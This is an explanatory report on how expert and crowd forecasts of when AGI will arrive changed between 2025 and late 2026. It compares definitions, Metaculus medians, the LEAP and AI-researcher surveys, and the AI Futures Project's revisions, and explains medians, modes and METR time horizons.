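# Is AGI likely in the 2020s? How expert forecasts changed between 2025 and the end of 2026

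## What counts as AGI and how to read a forecast of its date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. The word "general" distinguishes it from systems that do one thing well, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Several large companies say they aim to build AGI. Forecasters call their estimate of when it will arrive a timeline. A timeline is a probability distribution over dates, but the public usually hears only a single year.

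In early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all predicted AGI within about five years. Many observers then moved their own estimates later over the following months. In 2026 several moved theirs earlier again, to 2027 or 2028, while surveys of experts still pointed to mid-century. Forecasters disagree partly about the technology, but much of the disagreement arises because they mean different things by AGI, assume different things about governments, or report different points of the same probability distribution.

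### The definitions

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company does not specify how much work "most" means, or whether it includes physical work such as plumbing.

Researchers who run surveys need a more precise definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both require only that someone could build the machines, not that anyone uses them.

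About 1,900 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised* on the forecasting website Metaculus. The question requires a single system to meet four conditions. Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, lists one of them as a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges converse by text, image and audio and ask hard questions to identify the machine. The other conditions cover expert knowledge, programming and robotics.

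The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its definition of AGI, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), has a performance threshold and a price limit. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, tracks two milestones of its own, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues describe in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

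| Target | What has to be true | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Highly autonomous systems outperform people at most economically valuable work | Any measure of "most", any limit on cost, any test |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Adoption; tasks where being human is itself the point, such as jury service |
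| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | The same, for every occupation | The same |
| General AI (Metaculus) | One system passes four tests: adversarial conversation, expert questions, programming, robotics | Long independent projects; new scientific ideas |
| AGI (LEAP) | A commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | Physical work; the last tenth of each job; systems that a company keeps to itself |
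| SAR (AI Futures Project) | A company would sooner keep only its AI researchers than have the best human ones without AI | Every kind of work except AI research |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, enough to automate all white-collar work | Manual work; adoption |

The targets can't be put in a single order of difficulty. Robotics lags behind the rest of the field, so a system could do most office work and still fail Metaculus's test. A model could also pass that test and still be unable to do most remote jobs, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours points out in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its review of forecasts. A SAR might exist inside one company for months before LEAP's panellists had any commercial product to judge.

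Sources also define HLMI differently. In an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, it meant machines that can do most human professions about as well as a typical person, which is a far lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attaches the older wording to results from the harder question. 80,000 Hours has "better or more cheaply" where the newer survey has "and". It therefore helps to check the exact question behind an HLMI date before using it.

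Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that are easily confused. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then spreads into common products, and then measurably affects the economy or security. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

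Some researchers measure AI on a scale instead of setting a threshold for AGI. Sarma and colleagues also describe one such scale by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, who compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps.

### One survey, two dates

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues predates the past three years' progress, but it remains the best demonstration of how much a question's wording affects forecasts. The team surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Each participant gave three pairs of year and probability, and the team fitted a curve to each set, then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

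That is a gap of 69 years between two forecasts that should be nearly the same. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should already be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Those asked about full automation had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Considering specific cases may have made them more cautious. Some may have pictured physical labour when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have answered about adoption, although they were told not to.

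In the same survey, the wording of the question also changed the answers. This effect was smaller but arguably more troubling, because the definition of HLMI stayed the same. The team asked half the participants for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two. It is a fair summary of opinion in 2023, but it isn't reliable to within a decade.

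### Medians, modes and conditions

The median of a timeline is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, and the quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%. In late October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of November 2030 for its general AI question, with quartiles at March 2028 and October 2036. The crowd therefore saw a 25% chance that AGI would come after October 2036 or never. By early December the median had moved to April 2030.

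The October distribution is lopsided, with the later quartile almost six years from the median and the earlier one less than three. Most timelines have this shape because AGI cannot arrive before today but can be delayed almost without limit. Eli Lifland's forecast in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is an extreme case. He gave the full automation of coding at an AI company a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085.

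In a lopsided distribution, the median differs from the mode, which is the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030, and smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027, though the forecaster thinks it 80% likely that AGI will not arrive that year. The median is 2030, because that is when the running total passes 50%.

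This confusion has repeatedly affected how people read the best-known forecast in the field. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, which was their modal year when they published. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had perhaps one chance in five of moving at least that quickly. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with the group's newer medians, which made its change of mind look bigger than it was.

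Many forecasts also hold only if something else happens. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that they do. Without that assumption the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the even-odds date slips to the late 2050s. (This is rough, because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions.)

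The AI Futures Project's forecasts carry a different kind of condition, which is that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters adopted it in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where they admitted that they had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for government intervention, and that some of them had assumed there would be none. The November update by Lifland and colleagues likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, superintelligence arrives in 2040 because the American and Chinese governments act, and would have come in 2030 if they had not. Converting a forecast that assumes no slowdown into an unconditional one requires an estimate of how likely a slowdown is. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance by some date without a slowdown, and sees a 25% chance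 of a slowdown that would rule the date out, should report 45%.

### Who makes the forecasts

Leaders of AI companies see the next generation of systems before anyone else, and 80,000 Hours says they have been among the most accurate about recent progress. But they have products to sell and money to raise, they seldom define AGI precisely, and their past predictions have tended to be too early.

AI researchers in general understand the technology and have less at stake in any one company. But most are specialists, and knowing one family of algorithms well does not make someone good at judging trends across the whole field. The 2023 survey also suggests that many respondents had not thought the question through.

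Superforecasters, by contrast, have shown that they can assign accurate probabilities to events, mostly political and economic ones a few months or years away. But many of them know little about AI, and no one knows whether their skill carries over to a technology without precedent.

Crowd platforms such as Metaculus have good records on short-term questions, and their forecasts respond to news within days, while a survey may take a year. But the people who choose to answer questions about AGI are unusually interested in AI. Sarma and colleagues also describe a subtler bias. A platform needs a test that somebody can check, and such a test is usually narrower than the idea behind it and therefore easier to pass. That would make the forecast dates earlier, although the robotics condition has the opposite effect.

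Modellers such as the AI Futures Project write their assumptions as equations, so critics can change one and see how the forecast changes. Many of the inputs are still guesses. When the project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, which the modellers attributed mostly to better modelling and less to new evidence.

None of these groups forecasts in isolation. The Metaculus question page lists the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update among the factors pointing to earlier AGI. If the crowd's median then moves earlier, the shift partly reflects that update and is not a second, independent opinion.

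### Four technical terms

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. It writes out intermediate steps, checks them, and can abandon an approach that is failing. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024. Earlier chatbots could also reason step by step when asked, but they had little training in doing it well.

Much of that training is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely. The program might, for instance, compare a final number or run tests on code. No person has to grade the work, so developers can repeat the cycle millions of times. The method suits mathematics and programming, but it is much harder to apply to a business strategy or a research agenda, where no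 program can check whether the answer is right.

Inference scaling means using more computation on each question after training to get better results. A model can reason for longer, or several copies can try the same problem and the best attempt is then selected. In OpenAI's results for o1, accuracy on competition mathematics rose roughly with the logarithm of the computation, so each equal gain required multiplying the computation by about the same factor. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, this extra computation adds to the cost of every question.

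An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. Each model tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when *t* = *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always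 shorter. If *b* = 1, it is a quarter of *h*. In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes.

The time horizon is the length of the task for a human expert, though people often misread it as the length of time a model can work by itself. The model may finish in a fraction of that time. A 50% horizon of one day does not mean that a company can hand over a day's work and rely on the result, which is why some forecasters prefer the 80% figure. METR (2026) puts the usual error in the measure at a factor of two in either direction, and more for the strongest models. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The measure is especially weak for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of them took eight hours or more, and the organisation had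 timed people on only five of those.

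## How expert forecasts lengthened during 2025

At the start of 2025, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was four months old, and the company had just announced a stronger one, o3. Both could solve problems that earlier chatbots had failed badly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, attributes that winter's optimism about AGI to these two models and includes himself among the people who got very excited. Many forecasters predicted earlier dates for AGI that winter, then moved to later dates as the year went on.

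### The company leaders' claims

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog in early January that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. The post gave no date for AGI, but he told Bloomberg that it would probably come during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. In the same interview he called AGI "a very sloppy term", TIME reported. Two weeks after the post, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already built AGI, Altman told his followers to lower their expectations a hundredfold, according to Fortune (2025).

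Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious. In an interview published on 23 January (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*), he said AGI was "probably three to five years away", which meant 2028 to 2030. By AGI he meant a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans. He thought current models lacked long-term memory, planning at several levels and consistency across tasks, and could not invent their own scientific hypotheses. His examples of such invention were creating the game of Go and reaching relativity from what Einstein knew at the time.

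Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected what he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In February, after a summit in Paris, Anthropic said this would come possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". In March, Anthropic (2025) also gave a date for "powerful AI" in a submission to the White House, and defined the term by four abilities. The system would match or beat Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every digital tool that an office worker uses, work alone for days or weeks on a complex task, and control laboratory and factory equipment through digital connections. This is a more demanding target than LEAP's version of AGI, which only has to beat the 90th-percentile professional.

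Anthropic wrote in the submission that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its public summary, it said that it expected them in late 2026 or early 2027. That suggests better than even odds, whereas "could" is compatible with a one in four chance.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in the autumn of 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out what the prediction would require. He assumed that Anthropic meant a chance of about 50% and reasoned backwards from a system finished in March 2027. With AI's help, the company's research engineers would have to work 1.8 times as fast by March 2026 and five times as fast by September, and AI would have to take over research engineering completely by December. METR's trend pointed to much slower progress, with a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours at the end of 2026.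 Greenblatt gave the prediction a 6% chance because he thought it needed an algorithmic breakthrough of a size that comes about once a decade. He would count it as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, seven months from now, AI obviously could not automate AI research, other scientific work done at a computer, or most remote office jobs.

Others in the field were sceptical from the start. TIME's January report quoted an earlier remark by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that there was too much uncertainty about whether existing hardware could support AGI to make "categorical declarations". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the industry, disputed Altman's view that AGI was basically a solved problem.

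### What AI 2027 predicted

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues based it on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds coding agents good enough to speed up its own research. The agents help build better AI, which speeds up the research further. This loop, called an "intelligence explosion", takes AI past human level in mid-2027 and to superintelligence by early 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the group had seen no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

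The writers expected events to take longer than in their scenario. Their main milestone was a superhuman coder, an AI that matches a company's best programmers while working far faster and in many copies. Two versions of their model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for it. Lifland did not fully trust the model, so his own median was 2030, with AGI a year later. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the timeline forecast, expected the superhuman coder to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected. Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028 in February, before the scenario came out. The scenario stayed in 2027, still his most likely year, partly because "it would be annoying to change", according to Astral Codex Ten.

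The AI Futures Project later published a history of both men's median forecasts for AGI. Some of the older entries are reconstructed from loosely related statements.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
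| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both men pushed their forecasts back by roughly three to four years during 2025. But this only returned Lifland to his mid-2024 date, which was still 25 years earlier than his 2021 date. Kokotajlo's January 2026 date was close to his forecast from November 2020, when he put the "point of no return" around 2030.

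### From summer to autumn

Lifland attributes his move in July partly to corrections in the group's model and partly to evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. That month Nikola Jurkovic, who had worked on the timelines forecast, moved his median for AI that could do more than 95% of 2022's remote jobs from about three years away to about four. In August Kokotajlo attributed his own change to "improved timelines models & slightly slower than expected progress in general". FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) collects these statements and warns that the forecasters may not all have been forecasting the same event.

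OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and many people were disappointed. Wiblin says a story then spread among journalists and academics that GPT-5 was a massive failure and AI progress had more or less stopped. He thinks this was clearly wrong. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and GPT-5 was in line with the faster trend.

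GPT-5 also probably did not cause the whole change in forecasts, because the change began before its release. Metaculus's median for general AI had already moved from 2031 at the start of the year to 2033 in July, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* Lifland and Jurkovic had also lengthened their forecasts by then. Disappointment with GPT-5 probably strengthened a change of mood that had already begun among people who follow AI closely, and spread it to people who do not.

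In October, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry" and that the coding agents at the centre of *AI 2027* would take about a decade. When Patel asked what the bottlenecks were, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch quotes a post from the next day in which he called his timelines five to ten times more pessimistic than those heard at an AI party in San Francisco, but still quite optimistic compared with those of people who deny that AI is improving. Only a few years earlier, a forecast of around 2035 had counted as very early.

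Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents in December, when the newest models began doing most of his programming. This removed much of his argument about agents, though an agent that programs well is still some way from AGI.

FutureSearch had a different reason for doubt. *AI 2027* depends on at least one leading company spending most of its resources on AI for its own researchers. But by October 2025, OpenAI had launched a video app and shopping features, and xAI and Meta were promoting AI companions. Only Anthropic seemed to be concentrating on speeding up research, and FutureSearch thought it was the company most likely to slow down for safety reasons. FutureSearch called this light evidence, which seems right, since a company can sell consumer products and automate its research at the same time.

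### The revision of December 2025

At the end of December the AI Futures Project replaced its model. With Lifland's estimates for the inputs, the old version had put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new version put it in December 2031, almost five years later. The modellers divided the difference roughly as follows:

- New estimates for the inputs, mostly about how time horizons grow, added a year.
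- A smaller boost to research from AI that cannot yet automate all coding added two years.
- Slower projected growth in the leading company's computing power and staff added a year.
- Counting the computing power that experiments need, which the old model had left out, added another year.

Much of the two-year item came from fixing mistakes. The old model had assumed that software improvements do not get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much half-capable AI speeds up research. Only 0.6 of the five years came from AI progressing more slowly than the modellers had assumed, as measured by 80% time horizons. The best-known revision of the year was therefore weak evidence that AI had slowed down.

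Kokotajlo accepted the model's later dates with some reluctance. He still felt that events would follow *AI 2027*, only a year or two later than in the scenario, but he wrote that he was mostly going with the model. He gave a 9% chance that things would go "crazy" before the end of 2026, and a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050. He also had private information that pointed to earlier dates, and he expected to move his forecast earlier again within a few months, which he had done by April.

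Newspapers presented the revision as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It contrasted the earlier forecast of 2027 for autonomous coding with the new one of the early 2030s, but also mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected it to take longer.

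The AI Futures Project objected to similar articles in the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and other outlets. The articles compared the project's old mode, the single most likely year, with its newer medians, and some implied that the group had once been confident about 2027. Several also attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although the site showed results from Lifland's settings by default. The project accepted some of the blame because it had not made its old medians or its new mode easy to find. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's moved about three and a half years later.

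### The Metaculus series

The Metaculus question on general AI is the best continuous record of how forecasts changed, because its wording stayed the same. Wiblin gives the values for the start of 2025 and for January 2026. The late October figure comes from the page of a related Metaculus question by Anthony (2020). The "Years away" column gives the number of years from the date of each forecast to its median.

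| Date of the forecast | Median for general AI | Middle half of the distribution | Years away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | – | 6.5 | Wiblin |
| July 2025 | 2033 | – | about 8 | *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* |
| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 | – | 8.0 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | 7.6 | Anthony |
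| January 2026 | November 2033 | – | 7.8 | Wiblin |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 4.3 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | – | 3.4 | Metaculus |

The median forecast moved later by two years and four months during 2025. Most of that change had happened by July. Since a year also passed, the forecast wait for AGI grew by only about 16 months. The median moved by four months within October alone, so small changes between readings mean little.

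The crowd's median may have been even earlier than Wiblin's starting value. A copy of the Metaculus question, apparently made in early 2025, has a median of April 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from October 2026 to April 2038. If the copy does date from early 2025, excitement over reasoning models moved the median more than a year earlier before it moved back, and the median lengthened by more than three years during 2025. The median would now be back where it was at the height of that excitement.

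In the first half of 2026, the median moved three years earlier, which more than reversed the previous year's change. The crowd's earlier forecast of 2033 is now out of date.

### What the reviews concluded

Three reviews cover this period, and they differ mostly in how far back they go. 80,000 Hours published its review of expert forecasts in March 2025. It concludes that every group of experts has shortened its estimates in recent years, and that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion. None of the forecasts seemed reliable enough to rule AGI in or out by then. The February 2026 update also reports that Metaculus forecasts had lengthened, with the dates for a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI each moving two years later over the course of a year. But in 2020, Metaculus forecasters had expected AGI to take another 50 years.

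Wiblin recorded his account at the end of January 2026 and looked mainly at the previous 12 months. He said he would be "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027. He thought it imaginable in 2028 with surprising breakthroughs, and plausible in 2029 or 2030. He was also struck by how early even the supposedly late forecasts had become. In an article he cites, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that long-standing sceptics such as Marcus and the AI researcher Yann LeCun now expected human-level AI in about ten years. They had once thought it was decades away, if it was possible at all.

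Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in early 2026, found that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved earlier over about five years, although individual forecasters sometimes moved later. The central estimates from markets and models were now in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of researchers gave 2047. RAND considered the agreement between methods stronger evidence than the result of any one method, although the methods are not fully independent.

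The reviews and the forecasters themselves gave these reasons for caution:

- Training on problems with checkable answers made models better at mathematics and code, but the gains did not carry over to tasks such as booking a flight or organising an event.
- More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from longer thinking, which companies could not afford to increase again by as much.
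- Reinforcement learning is inefficient, because after hundreds of pages of reasoning a model may learn only whether its final answer was right.
- Models did not gain lasting skills on the job as a new employee does.
- AI became more useful at work much more slowly than it became impressive in demonstrations.
- AI research involves a lot besides programming, so even free and instant programming might speed it up only modestly.
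- Improvements get harder to find, so companies may need more and more help from AI just to keep up their current pace.
- By about 2032 the industry will already use so many of the world's chips, so much electricity and so many skilled staff that it can't keep growing as fast.
- AI's abilities are "jagged", meaning strong on some tasks and weak on others that look no harder, and large organisations change slowly in any case.
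- The forecasting methods are immature, with few resolved predictions to check them against and benchmarks that models soon master.

Most of these are reasons to expect slower progress later. They do not show that progress slowed in 2025, and there is some evidence that it did not. Wiblin describes a study of predictions made at the start of 2025 by people who expected AGI fairly soon. On average, they were about right on how well AI would do on benchmarks, but they greatly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined rate of $16 billion a year, and the companies reached $30 billion.

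Wiblin wasn't confident in the pessimistic argument either. Companies had run into diminishing returns before, first from training on more text and then from training on human feedback, and each time they had found something else to scale up. He also noted that many people already saw Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the company's coding tool, Claude Code, as progress toward AI that works independently. Anthropic had trained for those tasks directly, so the failure of skills to carry over from mathematics mattered less than it had seemed. People who had lengthened their forecasts mainly because of that failure therefore had reason to shorten them again.

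### Whether there was a consensus

Several well-informed people and groups moved their AGI forecasts later, but experts had not reached a consensus on later dates by the end of 2025. Besides Metaculus and the AI Futures Project, those who moved include Hassabis, who in early 2026 expected AGI in five to ten years at the earliest, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. That is at least two years later than his answer of January 2025. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, told the Irish Examiner that "a lot of other people" had also moved to later dates.

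Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly its original view, Greenblatt reports. In January 2026 Amodei still expected his "country of geniuses" within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added, "We may totally fail at this goal." That target was for one kind of work and doesn't show that he had changed his date for AGI. Sceptics such as Marcus and LeCun had moved towards earlier dates. The last large survey of AI researchers was from 2023, so it can't show what they thought about the events of 2025.

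The AI Futures Project wrote in its December update that there is "nothing close to an expert consensus", and forecasts at the turn of the year varied widely. Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was the end of 2030, the Metaculus crowd's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, while the researchers' survey gave 2047 for HLMI. Many close observers had lengthened their timelines by about two to three years, after shortening them by much more over the previous several years.

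The range "late 2020s to the 2040s" matches the middle half of the Metaculus distribution in late October 2025, which ran from October 2028 to June 2045. It describes one crowd's uncertainty about one question, not agreement among experts. The crowd put half of its probability outside the range, including a 25% chance of general AI before October 2028. By July 2026, the crowd had mainly lowered the chance it gave to a long delay. The later end of the range had moved almost nine years earlier, to October 2036, and the earlier end only seven months.

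## Surveys and panels that point to the 2040s or later, and how past forecasts fared

Between January and July 2026, Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for general AI from 2033 to 2030. Midway through that period, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its experts about AGI, and their median answer was 2050. Surveys of AI researchers also point to the middle of the century. LEAP's definition is harder to meet than Metaculus's test, which explains some of the 20-year gap. The rest probably comes from different views about how fast AI will improve and spread. Many of the people who hold those views have also made short-term forecasts, and the dates for enough of these have passed to compare them with what happened.

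### What the LEAP panel expects

LEAP uses the word "expert" broadly. Its panel included 277 experts in the autumn of 2025, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 97 of them as research staff at policy think tanks, 63 as computer scientists, 60 as economists and 57 as people from the AI industry. More than half therefore come from economics or policy. The same questions were also answered by 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

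In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they expect this if it happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming the panel does agree, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

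The plain chance of AGI by 2039 is therefore about 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%, and the chance by 2065 is about 60%.

These products are only approximate because the median of a set of products can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose three panellists give AGI an 80%, 95% and 40% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 10%, 50% and 25% chance of arriving by 2039. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But multiplying each panellist's two answers gives 8%, 47.5% and 10%, with a median of 10%. With other answers, the product of the medians could be too low instead.

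The question also depends on agreement, and a majority might not recognise AGI until some years after it exists, if ever. Part of the remaining 20% may be the chance that AGI arrives but people keep disagreeing about whether it has.

In an early LEAP wave, experts predicted what share of panellists would pick "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. Their average answer was 23%, which the report presented as the probability of rapid progress. The two measures are different because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after a reader pointed this out, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this problem because experts give a probability directly.

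The best reason to take 2050 seriously is that the definition is so broad. It covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so one kind of work that is hard to automate could delay the date for years, however good AI became at everything else. The price limit can only make the date later. A panellist could therefore expect AI to take over most programming and research by 2032 and still answer 2045.

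Other answers from the same wave are harder to reconcile with a long wait. The Institute asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, using a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or above, well over the roughly 20% they gave to AGI a year earlier. A few very high answers can pull an average above the median, which may explain part of the difference. Otherwise, many of these experts must think AI could matter as much as agriculture did without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

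Their forecasts for METR's time horizon are harder to reconcile. In April the best model completed tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months, but the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes one and a quarter doublings, so the two answers imply that the doubling time will rise to around three years as soon as 2026 ends. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. Many panellists probably answered each question separately, by intuition, though a few may have had a reason to expect such an abrupt change. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of three hours and six minutes.

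### Surveys of AI researchers

Expert estimates around mid-century date back at least to the mid-2010s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016; short version 2014) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. It used an easier definition of HLMI than the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which found a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027.

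That stability could mean that researchers have a good idea of how much work remains, or it could be a habit. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" bias, forecasters' tendency to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they make the forecast. The evidence for it comes from a small set of old predictions. The 2047 date that researchers gave in 2023 was 24 years away, and so was LEAP's 2050 date in 2026.

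Researchers' forecasts can change quickly, though, so the median is not a firm estimate. In AI Impacts' HLMI surveys, the median forecast for HLMI was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 only 14 months later. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 over the same period, which AI Impacts called eventful and which included the release of ChatGPT.

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. The researchers answered in the month that OpenAI announced o3,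 so their forecasts don't account for developments in the two years since. The commonly quoted 2047 date for HLMI comes from an even older survey.

People often object that the researchers who reply to these surveys don't represent the field. Sarma and colleagues suggest that respondents may be unusually optimistic about their field, which would make the true average date later than the published one. Grace and colleagues tested for response bias in the journal version of the 2023 survey and found that most groups responded at similar rates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method in more detail and attributes some of the criticism to the group's own terse write-up of the 2022 survey.

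The published date also depends on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, separates two steps. Analysts fit a smooth curve to the three points each respondent gave, then combine the curves into one. Both steps require judgement. For the first, many curves pass near the same three points, and they can differ widely for years the respondent never mentioned.

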